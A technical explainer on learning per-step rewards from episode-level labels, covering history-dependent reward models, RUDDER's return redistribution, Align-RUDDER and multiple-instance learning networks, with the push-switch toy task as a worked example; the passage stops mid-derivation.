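# Recurrent and multiple-instance reward models learned from episode and segment labels

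## Learning step rewards from a label on the whole episode

Recurrent and multiple-instance reward models are machine-learning models that turn one judgement of a whole stretch of behaviour into a reward for each step. They are used in reinforcement learning, in which an agent, such as a program that steers a robot, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Standard algorithms need a reward after every action, which is hard for people to supply. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) gives driving and stacking books on a shelf as examples of tasks where a precise reward for each move is hard to write down but judging the result at the end is feasible. In the paper's method, a person watches an episode, which is one complete attempt at the task, and gives it one of K scores, from 0 to K − 1.

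The simplest approach, and still the normal one, is to treat the episode's label as a single reward for everything the agent did. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training language models by reinforcement learning, gives the usual recipe for agents that call tools over many steps, which is to grade the final answer and apply that one score to the whole trajectory. It describes credit for individual turns as an open problem. Under this recipe, a sensible action in a failed episode gets the same blame as the mistake that ruined it, and only a large number of episodes will average this out.

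A model can grade whole episodes well and still grade individual steps poorly. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 1,117 videos of real robots to test 27 models that score robot behaviour. The best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough for selecting and filtering them, but scores within an attempt tracked how much of the attempt had elapsed more closely than the actual state of the task. One model, RoboReward, which outputs a grade from 1 to 5 at the end of an episode, filtered finished attempts well but was the worst at detecting lost progress. These are mostly large models built on pretrained vision and language networks, unlike the small recurrent networks described below, but both show the same gap between grading episodes and grading steps.

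### Two models of the return

At each time step $t$, the agent observes a state $s_t$, such as a robot's position and joint angles, and takes an action $a_t$. A trajectory $\xi$ is the sequence of states and actions in all or part of an episode, and its total value is the return $G(\xi)$. In textbook reinforcement learning, the rewards are given and the return is their sum. Here, the label gives the return or an approximation of it, and the rewards are unknown.

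Most work on learning rewards from people has assumed a Markovian, or memoryless, reward, which depends on the current state and action alone. For a trajectory of $T$ steps the return is then

$$G(\xi)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}R(s_t,a_t).$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2020) gives the example of a robot that should bring coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. If the state records only what is happening now, the same delivery is sometimes rewarded and sometimes not. An agent that assumes the reward doesn't depend on past events may learn to always make coffee or never make it, depending on how often people ask and how large the penalty is for making a cup.

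The repair is to let the reward depend on a summary of the past. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, write the history-dependent return as

$$G(\xi)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r_t,\qquad h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t),\qquad r_t=R(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1}).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for step $t$, and the vector $h$ is the hidden state. It starts every episode at a fixed value $h_0$, and the function $\delta$ updates it at each step. The reward depends on $h_{t+1}$ because the update happens first. If $R$ ignores $h$, the model reduces to the memoryless equation.

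Learning means choosing a reward function $R'$, an update rule $\delta'$ and a starting value $h'_0$ that together minimise the squared error on the labels of $N$ trajectories:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(G(\xi_i)-\hat G(\xi_i)\big)^2.$$

The prediction $\hat G(\xi_i)$ is the sum of the rewards that $R'$ assigns to the steps of trajectory $i$, and $\delta'$ updates the hidden state at each step, starting from $h'_0$.

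No step reward appears in this objective as a target. The model has to find step rewards whose totals come out right.

Early and colleagues allow the hidden state to depend on past states and actions, but require that it not influence later environment states. They describe it as a second system that "spectates" on the environment without intervening. A judge's running impression of a gymnast meets this condition. If a hidden fault changes how a robot moves, the condition fails and the task belongs to the wider class of partially observable problems.

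### The push switch

One of the toy problems that Early and colleagues built to check their models makes the cost of having no memory easy to calculate. Each step is a pair (press, value). A press flips a switch, which starts off, and a value counts towards the return only while the switch is on. The position of the switch is not part of the pair. Take two trajectories with the same two steps in opposite orders:

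| Trajectory | Step | Press | Value | Switch after the press | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | on | 0 |
| A | 2 | 0 | 5 | on | 5 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 5 | off | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 | on | 0 |

Trajectory A has return 5 and trajectory B has return 0. A memoryless model must predict the same return, $c = R(1,0)+R(0,5)$, for both, because the order of the terms does not change their sum. The mean squared error over the pair is $\tfrac12\big[(5-c)^2+c^2\big]$, which has a minimum of 6.25 at $c=2.5$. Using a larger network or more copies of the same data cannot reduce the error below this minimum.

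Storing one bit $h$, with 0 for off and 1 for on, removes the error. The update rule flips $h$ only on a press, and the reward is the value times $h_{t+1}$. The value 5 arrives when $h=1$ in A and when $h=0$ in B, so the predicted returns are 5 for A and 0 for B.

Early and colleagues generated 5,000 random trajectories of 10 to 20 steps for each toy problem and repeated training ten times. Their memoryless network failed on the push switch but handled the toggle switch, a control version that needs no memory because every step shows the switch position. The failure therefore comes from the missing memory rather than a general weakness of the network. In a third problem, a dial moves up and down by varying amounts and multiplies each value. The memoryless network's mean squared error on returns for this problem was 5.49, compared with 0.43 or less for all three recurrent models.

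A model can fit the returns without finding the correct step rewards. On trajectories A and B alone, a rule that gives a reward of 5 for a press on the first step, and nothing for anything else, also predicts both returns exactly, even though the true rule rewards the value rather than the press. Longer and more varied trajectories rule out many such rules, since a press followed by a value of 3 must now earn 3, but a low error on returns does not by itself show that the step rewards are correct. Early and colleagues found that, on both the push switch and the dial, one model could predict returns better than another but step rewards worse.

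### Why a person's label might depend on history

The push switch has memory built in. Whether people's labels also depend on memory is an empirical question, and Early and colleagues describe three kinds of case in which they might. First, some tasks have an order. A gymnastics judge scores a routine of several manoeuvres, and what counts as good at any moment depends on the current manoeuvre, although nobody can state exactly where one ends and the next begins. Second, some judgements depend on mood. The owner of a household robot may want a different dinner, or a gentler style of driving, after a bad day. Third, people have biases in how they add up an experience, even when each moment of it has a fixed value to them.

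The best-studied bias of this sort is the peak-end rule: people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, describes the experiment that made it famous, by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues. Volunteers held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful, though less so. When asked which trial to repeat, a significant majority chose the longer one. A sum of memoryless rewards cannot reproduce that choice if every painful second has a negative reward, because the longer trial contains all the pain of the shorter one plus the pain of the extra 30 seconds.

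The history-dependent equation can represent the rule. If an evaluator's label is the average of the best moment and the last moment, moments worth 2, 8 and 4 get a label of 6, and the same moments in the order 8, 4, 2 get a label of 5, although both orderings sum to 14. The hidden state only needs to hold the highest value so far and the latest value. If each step's reward is the change in the running score (2, then 6, then −2 in the first ordering), the rewards add up to the label of 6.

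Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and people's retrospective evaluations. The length of the experience had almost no effect, but the plain average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well as peak and end did. When every episode has the same length, a memoryless reward model can represent this average, because it is a sum divided by a constant. The case for memory is stronger when episodes differ in length, since computing the average then requires at least a count of the steps.

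*End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews the conditions under which the peak-end rule holds. It cites work across three national samples in which the duration-weighted average of people's feelings best predicted how they rated an ordinary day, and people largely ignored the ending. *Mental effort and discomfort* reports a result more favourable to the rule. In a demanding mental task, peak, end and average each helped to predict the overall rating, but the sum of the moment-by-moment ratings did not. All of these people were rating their own pain, effort or mood. Grading a video of a robot is probably more like rating an ordinary day than rating a colonoscopy, so it seems unsafe to assume that the effect would be the same size.

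Evidence from people grading agents is harder to interpret. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) collected real-time feedback from 50 evaluators. For each task, it took eight short stretches of behaviour and compared each with the most similar stretch at least 100 time steps away. The behaviour was nearly identical, but the feedback was very different. *Pref-GUIDE* concludes that human feedback is inconsistent. That may well be right, but a reward that depends on what happened earlier would produce the same pattern. Telling the two explanations apart would require showing people the same clip after different beginnings.

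### How a recurrent network carries the past forward

If the past does matter, the model needs an update rule $\delta'$, and in most tasks nobody knows what the rule should track. A recurrent neural network can learn the rule. At every step, it uses the same weights to compute the next hidden state from the previous hidden state and the features $x_t$ of the current state and action. Plain recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences because the influence of an early step on a late error is a product with one factor per step, which tends to shrink toward zero or grow extremely large.

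The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, eases this with a separate memory vector $c$, the cell, and with gates. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, computed afresh at each step, that multiplies another vector and so lets its entries through or blocks them. In the now standard version there are three:

$$f_t=\sigma(W_f[x_t,h_t]+b_f),\quad i_t=\sigma(W_i[x_t,h_t]+b_i),\quad o_t=\sigma(W_o[x_t,h_t]+b_o),$$

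$$c_{t+1}=f_t\odot c_t+i_t\odot\tanh(W_c[x_t,h_t]+b_c),\qquad h_{t+1}=o_t\odot\tanh(c_{t+1}).$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry, and training sets the weights $W$ and offsets $b$. The forget gate $f$ controls how much of the old cell is kept, the input gate $i$ controls how much new content is added, and the output gate $o$ controls how much of the cell passes into the hidden state. When $f$ is near 1 and $i$ is near 0, the cell stays almost unchanged from step to step, so a press on step 3 can still affect the reward for step 90. The training signal also passes backwards through the cell almost unchanged.

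The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a later and lighter design that has no separate cell and only two gates, an update gate $z$ and a reset gate $\rho$:

$$z_t=\sigma(W_z[x_t,h_t]+b_z),\qquad \rho_t=\sigma(W_\rho[x_t,h_t]+b_\rho),$$

$$\tilde h_t=\tanh(W_h[x_t,\rho_t\odot h_t]+b_h),\qquad h_{t+1}=(1-z_t)\odot h_t+z_t\odot\tilde h_t.$$

The new hidden state is a blend of the old one and a candidate $\tilde h_t$. The reset gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate.

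A single GRU unit is enough for the push switch, and its weights can be set by hand. The update gate is $\sigma(20p-10)$, where $p$ is 1 for a press and 0 otherwise, so it is almost fully open on a press and almost shut without one. The reset gate stays open, and the candidate state is $\tanh(2-2.07h)$. A press moves the state from 0 to about 0.96, or from 0.96 back to about 0. The hidden state runs 0, 0.96, 0.96 on trajectory A and 0, 0, 0.96 on trajectory B, so the value 5 occurs with the switch "on" in A and "off" in B. The output layers then need only approximate the product of value and state. Training has to find weights like these from the returns alone, by tracing the error on each total back through every step's reward and hidden state, and it is not guaranteed to succeed.

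### Trajectories as bags

Planning researchers studied history-dependent rewards long before anyone tried to learn them from human labels. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) attached rewards to formulas that a person had to write in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what has happened so far. Their algorithm converted such a problem into an equivalent one with a memoryless reward by adding the relevant history to the state. A follow-up the next year, *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, gives the example of rewarding an agent for reaching a goal within $k$ steps of a request, and does the conversion by adding variables that track whether each formula is currently true. For the push switch, one added variable ("the switch is on") would be enough.

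Later work used learning algorithms for that job. *RUDDER* (2018) redistributed late rewards over the steps of a trajectory and proved that the best redistribution is in general not Markovian. Gaon and Brafman had their agent record which histories led to a reward, fitted a finite-state machine to the records, and added the machine's current state to the agent's own state. Their agent could observe when a reward arrived, which an agent with one label per episode cannot do.

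Early and colleagues closed that gap in 2022 by noticing that the problem already existed under another name. Multiple-instance learning, or MIL, deals with labels on groups of items when the items themselves have none. A pathologist may mark a whole tissue slide as cancerous, for example, without marking any patch of it. The group is a bag and its members are instances. The squared-error objective for trajectories is a MIL problem term by term:

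| Multiple-instance learning | Reward learning | Push switch, trajectory A |
|---|---|---|
| Bag | Trajectory or segment | (1,0), (0,5) |
| Instance | One state and action | (0,5) |
| Bag label, known | Return | 5 |
| Instance label, unknown | Reward for the step | 0, then 5 |
| Interaction between instances | Hidden state | Switch position |

The simplest MIL methods treat a bag as an unordered collection of independent instances. A method that predicts a value for each instance independently and adds the values is identical to the memoryless reward model, so that model's failure on the push switch is a known limitation. Trajectories need ordered bags whose instances affect one another, and MIL researchers had already used LSTMs for those. MIL models can be embedding-space models, which compress the bag into one vector and predict the label from it, or instance-space models, which predict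 a value for each instance and add the values.

Later work has extended the idea beyond recurrent networks. In *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward*, Tang, Cai and colleagues (2025) treat parts of a trajectory as bags, each with a single history-dependent reward, and process them with an attention-based model. A related paper by the same group, *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards* (2024), argues against assuming that a delayed label is a plain sum of memoryless step rewards.

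Early and colleagues did not test their models on labels from people. Every label in their 2022 experiments came from an oracle, a hand-written true reward function that gave the exact return for each trajectory. They acknowledge that this is unusually rich information, because people find it easier to compare two trajectories than to put a number on one, label only a fraction of what an agent does, and make mistakes. Of these three differences, they tested only the mistakes, which they simulated by swapping labels between trajectories.

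## Predicting the return and rewarding changes in the prediction

*RUDDER* (2018, final version 2019) used an LSTM to turn one return per episode into a reward for every step, four years before Early and colleagues treated trajectories as bags. Its purpose was to speed up learning, not to find out what people want. The return came from the environment, often as a game score, but only long after the actions that produced it.

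A long delay between an action and its reward hurts both standard ways of estimating how good the action is. Temporal-difference learning corrects the estimate for each step using the estimate for the next, so information about a late reward moves back through the episode gradually. *RUDDER* proves that the number of updates this takes grows exponentially with the delay. Monte Carlo learning avoids this slow process by averaging whole returns, but it mixes each action's effect with the effects of later random events. Both problems would shrink if the reward arrived at the step that made it likely.

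### Rewards as changes in a prediction

After each step $t$, the LSTM outputs $\hat G_t$, a prediction of the return of the whole episode. It bases this on the steps so far, which form a prefix of the trajectory. The reward for the step is the change in the prediction:

$$r_t=\hat G_t-\hat G_{t-1},\qquad \hat G_{-1}=0.$$

In the sum of these rewards, every prediction except the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the last one survives:

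$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r_t=(\hat G_0-0)+(\hat G_1-\hat G_0)+\dots+(\hat G_{T-1}-\hat G_{T-2})=\hat G_{T-1}.$$

Predictions of 2, 6 and 5, for example, give rewards of 2, 4 and −1, which add up to the final prediction, 5. If the final prediction is right, the step rewards therefore add up to the label.

The sum comes out this way however bad the intermediate predictions are, so training has to make them meaningful. *RUDDER* uses one squared error for the end of the episode and another for all the prefixes:

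$$L_{\text{end}}=\big(G-\hat G_{T-1}\big)^2,\qquad L_{\text{prefix}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(G-\hat G_t\big)^2.$$

The version for Atari video games minimises $L_{\text{end}}$ plus one tenth of the sum of $L_{\text{prefix}}$ and two further losses. The first trains the network to forecast its own output ten steps ahead, and the second trains it on side tasks such as predicting the score over the next 10 and 50 frames. The prediction that minimises $L_{\text{prefix}}$ is the average return of all episodes that begin with the same prefix. Without that loss, the intermediate predictions have no target of their own, as in the embedding-space LSTM that Early and colleagues tested, which takes the same differences but trains only on the final prediction.

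The end gets more weight because the return is less uncertain there. The project began with a failed attempt to use an LSTM as an ordinary value function, which predicts future reward. Early in an episode, the return is still too uncertain to give a clear training signal. *RUDDER* reports that errors near the end first made the network store key events from the beginning of the episode. The redistributed rewards were good enough to solve tasks while the early predictions were still too inaccurate to serve as a value function.

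On trajectories A and B of the push switch, the return is certain after the first step, because only A starts with a press. A well-trained LSTM predicts 5 after the press and still predicts 5 after the second step, when the value arrives. The press therefore gets a reward of 5 and the second step gets 0, whereas the true rewards are 0 and 5. Both steps of B get 0.

With more variety in the data, the reward is split between the press and the collection that follows. Suppose the value collected after a press is 5 or 1 with equal probability. The prediction after the press is then 3, so the press receives a reward of 3, collecting a value of 5 receives another 2, and collecting a value of 1 receives −2. The totals are still 5 and 1, but collecting a value of 1 is penalised, even though it adds to the return, because it is less than the network predicted. Rewards of this kind measure how much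 a step changed the expected outcome. They are useful for training an agent, but they would mislead anyone who wanted to know which steps a labeller valued.

If the label is only success or failure, scored as 1 or 0, the prediction is a probability of success. The reward for each step is then the change in that probability.

### Return equivalence and the optimal redistribution

The central idea in *RUDDER* is a condition under which redistributing rewards does not change which behaviour is best. Two decision processes are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) has the same expected return in both. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return, so return-equivalent processes have the same best policies. Any redistribution, even a very poor one, meets the condition if it preserves the total reward of every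 episode.

A redistribution is optimal if, after any step, the expected sum of all later rewards is zero. Nothing is then left for the agent to wait for. Let $q(s,a)$ be the expected final return after action $a$ in state $s$, given the policy that the agent currently follows. *RUDDER* proves that a redistribution based on the current and previous steps is optimal exactly when

$$\mathbb E[r_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1},s_t,a_t]=q(s_t,a_t)-q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}).$$

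The rewards after step $t$ then telescope to the final value of $q$ minus $q(s_t,a_t)$. This difference is zero on average, because $q(s_t,a_t)$ is the average of the outcomes that can follow. In the push-switch example with random values, the 2 and −2 that follow a press cancel in the same way.

The optimal reward is generally not Markovian because the right-hand side contains the previous state and action. The same step can be an improvement after one predecessor and a setback after another. But this reward makes the agent's problem much easier. The expected immediate reward of an action equals $q(s_t,a_t)$ minus an offset that depends only on the state, so the agent can rank the actions available in a state by averaging their immediate rewards.

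The theorem assumes that the final state contains everything the delayed reward depends on. For the push switch, the state would have to include the switch position and the total so far. The optimal redistribution is also specific to one policy, because $q$ changes when the agent's behaviour changes. The method therefore keeps retraining the LSTM as the agent learns.

### The correction and its price

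No real network predicts every return exactly. To keep the totals right anyway, *RUDDER* adds one more reward at the end of each episode:

$$r_{\text{end}}=G-\hat G_{T-1}.$$

If the return is 5 and the final prediction is 4.4, the correction is 0.6. The experiments also used a variant that spreads the correction evenly over the steps. With either variant, the rewards add up to exactly $G$ in every episode, so a poor network can only slow learning and doesn't change which policies are best.

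This guarantee needs the true return $G$ of every new episode. A game supplies it for free. A reward model that someone has fitted to a fixed set of labelled trajectories is in a different position, because its purpose is to score new behaviour that nobody has labelled. Without $G$ there is no correction, and a policy $\pi$ trained on the model's rewards maximises

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\hat G]=\mathbb E_\pi[G]+\mathbb E_\pi[\hat G-G],$$

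where $\hat G$ is now the final prediction. The last term is the model's average error on the trajectories that the policy produces. If it were the same for all policies, it would do no harm. If the best policy leads every other by a margin $m$, it stays the best as long as the average error is smaller than $m/2$ in size for every policy. A low error on the labelled set does not ensure this, since new policies can produce trajectories unlike any in the set.

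The push switch shows how the guarantee can fail. Suppose a model has seen only A and B and predicts both returns perfectly. In a new trajectory C, the agent presses on both steps, so the second press turns the switch off just as the value 5 arrives. Nothing in the two labels determines the model's prediction for C. The table assumes that it ends at 6:

| Trajectory | Steps | Rewards from the model | Model's total | True return | Correction needed |
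|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1,0), (0,5) | 5, 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | (0,5), (1,0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | (1,0), (1,5) | 5, 1 | 6 | 0 | −6 |

With the correction, C earns 0 in total and the agent learns to prefer A. Without it, C looks better than A, so the agent learns to press twice, which earns nothing. Policy training makes such cases more likely to matter because it searches for trajectories that the model scores highly. So the theorem in *RUDDER* justifies redistributing a known return, but not replacing an unknown return with a prediction.

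### Keeping the credit on the right step

Even with correct totals, the credit can go to the wrong step. Suppose an agent must pick up a key to open a door at the end of the episode, and each state includes a bit that shows whether the agent has the key. A network can predict the return from the bit in the last state alone, without remembering when the agent picked up the key, so that action may get no reward. *RUDDER* calls this problem explaining away, in which a later state accounts for the return in place of the action that caused it.

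The countermeasure is to feed the network differences between consecutive states. The difference in the key bit is zero at every step except the pickup, so the LSTM must store that event to predict the return. The prefix loss, which rewards early predictions, also encourages this. The theory assumes that the differences are statistically independent of one another, which is unlikely for video frames. For Atari, the network received the current frame as well as the pixel differences between consecutive frames, so some explaining away is still possible.

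The LSTM itself is simpler than the standard one. *RUDDER* removes the forget gate and the output gate, since both can alter the effect of an input long after it arrived. In the notation used earlier, the Atari version keeps

$$i_t=\sigma(W_i h_t+b_i),\qquad c_{t+1}=c_t+i_t\odot\tanh(W_c x_t+b_c),\qquad h_{t+1}=c_{t+1}.$$

Each cell now keeps a running total. The input gate's offset starts at an average of −5, which lets through about 0.7% of the input, so by default the network stores almost nothing. The network can still represent the push switch by counting the presses that turn it on in one cell and the presses that turn it off in another. The difference between the two counts is the switch position.

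The argument for using an LSTM rather than a feedforward network also rests on this tendency to store nothing. A feedforward network has no memory, so it would have to predict the return afresh from each state and action. Suppose the expected return stays at 5 for three steps. A feedforward network might predict 5.3, 4.8 and 5.1, and the changes would produce rewards of −0.5 and 0.3 for steps that made no difference. An LSTM that predicts 5.3 at the first step and then stores nothing new would predict 5.3 at the next two steps as well, so both changes would be zero. *RUDDER* adds that an LSTM can reuse stored information, which tends to make its errors smaller, and that errors based on the same hidden state mostly cancel. The argument is plausible, but it describes only a tendency, and the paper lists spurious rewards among the method's limitations.

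### Experiments on small tasks and Atari games

*RUDDER* first compares methods on three artificial tasks, each designed to expose a weakness of a competing approach. It measures learning time as the number of episodes an agent needs to reach 90% of the best possible return, with 100 trials at each of several delays.

In the first task, an agent on a grid can run away from a bomb at once or go and defuse it, which gives a reward of 1,000 at the end of the episode half of the time. Each move towards the bomb gives a small negative reward and each move away a small positive one, so the immediate rewards favor running away, which is the worse choice. In the second task, only the agent's first choice matters. It then moves at random, and every state it visits raises or lowers the final reward, adding noise that obscures the effect of the choice. In the third, moving up and then right gives an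 immediate reward of -50 and a reward of 150 at the end, while any other first two moves give 50 immediately and nothing later.

The method was significantly faster than every competitor on all three tasks, and its advantage grew with the delay. On the third task, a standard temporal-difference method, Q(λ), needed an average of 14,720 episodes at a delay of 6 steps and 186,874 at a delay of 20. *RUDDER* needed roughly 1,000 at both. The best of the reward-shaping methods, which add extra rewards to the original ones, needed 35,852 at a delay of 20. However, according to the appendix, plain Monte Carlo learning, which was not part of this comparison, solves the third task very fast. The result therefore shows an advantage only over methods that pass reward estimates backwards.

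The Atari test covered 52 games, with three random seeds per game and 200 million frames of training. The baseline was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Adding redistribution gave faster learning on average in 32 games, against 20 for the baseline, and higher final scores in 29 games, against 23. A 29 to 23 split could easily arise by chance. The evidence for the method comes more from individual games, especially the four that the paper selected for their delayed rewards: Bowling, Seaquest, Solaris and Venture.

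| Game | Final score, PPO | Final score with redistribution | Reported behaviour of the redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56.3 | 192 | Rewarded actions that steered the ball towards the pins |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 | Rewarded surfacing to refill oxygen |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 | No specific explanation |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 | Rewarded moving towards the treasure |
| Breakout | 430 | 352 | LSTM learned slowly |
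| Double Dunk | −0.3 | −5.1 | Explaining away |
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 | Spurious rewards |
| Qbert | 28,763 | 16,631 | Overfitted to the first levels |

These experiments do not test the theorem cleanly. The Atari version computes rewards while a game is still running, before the final return needed for an exact correction is known. It also keeps the original game rewards as a fallback. The policy update mixes two estimates of how good an action was, one from the original rewards and one from the redistributed rewards, and the weight on the second depends on how well the LSTM predicted the return. That weight falls to zero once the error reaches 2, with returns limited to between −10 and 10. A reward model trained on a fixed set of human labels would have no original rewards to fall back on.

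*RUDDER* states two other limitations. The method may not help when rewards arrive promptly, because training the LSTM takes extra time. LSTMs also have trouble with very long sequences. For Atari, the LSTM trained on chunks of 512 steps rather than whole games, and its training signal travelled back at most 128 steps.

### Alignment when there are few demonstrations

An LSTM also needs many episodes, including some with high returns, which an agent may almost never produce on its own in hard tasks. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2022) instead starts from a handful of successful demonstrations. An LSTM does badly with such data because there are few examples and they all have high returns, so training also requires random episodes with very low returns for contrast. Trained only on these two extremes, the network generalises poorly to episodes between them.

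Their replacement comes from bioinformatics, where researchers line up related protein sequences to find the parts that evolution has preserved. Demonstrations that follow the same strategy should likewise share their important events, in the same order. The method has five steps:

1. Group the changes between consecutive states into a small number of event types, around 20, so that each demonstration becomes a sequence of events.
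2. Set the scores for matching events. Matching an event with itself scores $1/p$, where $p$ is how often the event occurs in the demonstrations, so rare events count for more. Matching two different events usually carries a small penalty.
3. Line up all the demonstrations, with gaps where necessary, so that the total score is as high as possible.
4. Build a profile from the result, which gives a score for each event at each position.
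5. Align every prefix of a new episode with the profile. The reward for a step is the change in the alignment score, multiplied by a constant that brings the scores into the range of the returns.

The last step is the same as before, except that an alignment score replaces the LSTM's prediction. Patil and colleagues also add the same correction at the end of the episode, so their guarantee also requires someone to supply the true return of each new episode. The correction matters here because the score measures similarity to the demonstrations, so an agent that finds a different but equally good strategy may get a low score until the correction is added.

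They compared the two models in a one-dimensional world where an agent must collect a key and then open a chest. They trained each model on 2, 5 or 10 episodes and tested it on 1,000 new ones, over ten trials. A model counted as detecting a key event if it gave that step more than the average reward in the sequence. Averaged over the three training sizes, alignment detected 96% of the key events and the LSTM 46%. The task suits alignment well because every successful episode contains the same two events in the same order. The full method also mined a diamond in the video game Minecraft, a much harder task, "though not frequently".

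*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a language model's written reasoning. It divides the reasoning into segments and rewards each one by how much it changes the probability that the model itself assigns to a reference answer and solution, without using a separate LSTM.

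## Predicting each step's reward and adding them up

Taking differences between predictions is an indirect way to get step rewards. A network can instead output a reward at every step and be trained to make the rewards for each trajectory add up to its label. Early and colleagues compared the two approaches using four small networks built from the same parts. On one task, the indirect approach predicted returns to within about 2 points, but its step rewards were less accurate than guessing zero at every step.

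### Four networks from the same parts

Each network starts with a feature extractor $F$, which turns the current state and action into a feature vector $x_t$, and ends with a head network $H$, which outputs a single number. Three of the four have an LSTM in between. They differ in what goes into the head and in what its output means:

| Model | Reward for step $t$ | Predicted return during training |
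|---|---|---|
| Memoryless network | $H(x_t)$ | Sum of the rewards |
| Embedding-space LSTM | $H(h_{t+1})-H(h_t)$, computed after training | $H(h_T)$ |
| Instance-space LSTM | $H(h_{t+1})$ | Sum of the rewards |
| Instance-space LSTM with skip connection | $H([h_{t+1},x_t])$ | Sum of the rewards |

Here $h_{t+1}$ is the hidden state after step $t$, $h_T$ is the hidden state at the end of the trajectory, and square brackets denote concatenation. For the embedding-space LSTM, the first reward is $H(h_1)$, because the predicted total before the first step counts as zero.

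All four minimise the squared error between the label and the predicted return. For the three models that add up rewards, the loss on one trajectory and its slope with respect to any single reward are

$$L=\Big(G-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r_t\Big)^2,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_t}=-2\,(G-\hat G).$$

The slope is the same for every step, so if a model predicts a return of 3 for push-switch trajectory A, whose true return is 5, training pushes the predicted rewards for the press and for the value up equally hard. Only the contrast with other trajectories can separate them. When the model predicts 3 for both A and B, training pushes the predicted reward for the step (0, 5) up in A and down in B. The model can fit both only if its hidden state differs between the two trajectories. The training signal therefore also passes back from the second step's reward to the hidden state after the first step,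 and from there to the weights that process a press.

In the embedding-space LSTM, the training signal starts only at the final output $H(h_T)$ and passes back through the hidden states. The LSTM can still learn to store a press this way. But during training, the head receives only the last hidden state, and the model doesn't compute step rewards, so no error corrects them.

The skip connection gives the head the extractor's features for the current step along with the hidden state, so the hidden state needs to hold only the history. In most of the experiments below, the extractor outputs 32 features and the hidden state has two numbers. Without the skip connection, the head has to compute the reward from those two numbers alone, so they must carry everything that matters about the current step as well as the past. Early and colleagues chose two numbers because they knew two were enough to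 store the true memory in every task, and two can be plotted. All their main results use this size, so part of the benefit of the skip connection may come from the hidden state being so small.

### Where the designs come from

The memoryless network is a standard MIL model, which *Revisiting Multiple Instance Neural Networks* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2016) called mi-Net. It predicts a probability for each instance, then combines them by taking their maximum, their average or a smooth compromise between the two. The same paper introduced MI-Net, an embedding-space network that classified bags more accurately in most cases but gives no predictions for instances. The bag labels in that paper were yes or no, such as whether any shape of a molecule binds to a target. A return is a total, so the reward models sum their predictions for each step instead of taking the maximum or average.

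A popular compromise is attention pooling, which Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed as a way to make embedding-space models easier to interpret. A small network gives each instance a weight $a_k$, and the bag's vector is the weighted average

$$z=\sum_{k}a_k x_k,\qquad a_k\ge 0,\qquad \sum_k a_k=1.$$

Large weights mark the instances that mattered most, such as the suspicious patches on a tissue slide. But the weights cannot serve as rewards, because they add up to 1 rather than to the return, and they are never negative, so a helpful step and a harmful one can get the same weight. The average also ignores the order of the steps. Trajectories A and B of the push switch contain the same two steps, so they produce the same $z$ and the same prediction. The mean squared error therefore cannot fall below 6.25, the error of a memoryless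 model.

The embedding-space LSTM comes from *In Defense of LSTMs for addressing Multiple Instance Learning Problems* (Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars, 2019). They used the LSTM's memory on bags with no natural order, and shuffled the instances during training so that their order would not affect the result. In one test, a bag of handwritten digits counted as positive only if it contained both a 3 and a 6. The LSTM misclassified 3.5% of the bags, compared with 27% to 29% for attention pooling and another specialised method. In practice, their network read each bag in both directions, which a reward model that scores steps as they happen cannot do because the later steps have not happened yet.

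Their way of getting predictions for single instances also fails on trajectories. They gave the trained network each instance alone, as a bag of one. On images of colon tissue, this classified individual cell nuclei with a mean accuracy of 83%, close to the 85% of a network trained on labelled nuclei. On the push switch, a bag containing only (0, 5) has a return of 0, because the switch starts off. The method would therefore give that step a reward of 0 in every trajectory, including A, where it earns 5. Early and colleagues avoid this problem by taking differences between partial predictions, each of which includes the history up to that step.

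The same choice arises with time series. *MIHT* (2026) notes that the simplest MIL methods for time series treat each record as an instance and ignore the order, while those built on LSTMs or hidden Markov models handle sequences but are black boxes. This objection applies only partly to an instance-space LSTM, because its step rewards are readable even if its hidden state is not. *Not All Data are Good Labels* (2025) describes two 2024 methods, one by Early and colleagues, that treat each time point as an instance and classify a series from the predictions at those points, which makes the result easier to interpret.

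### Why a correct total does not fix the steps

In trajectory A of the push switch, a reward of 5 on the press fits the label just as well as the true reward of 5 on the valued step. The ambiguity is general. Take the true rewards and any function $\varphi$ of the hidden state, and define new rewards

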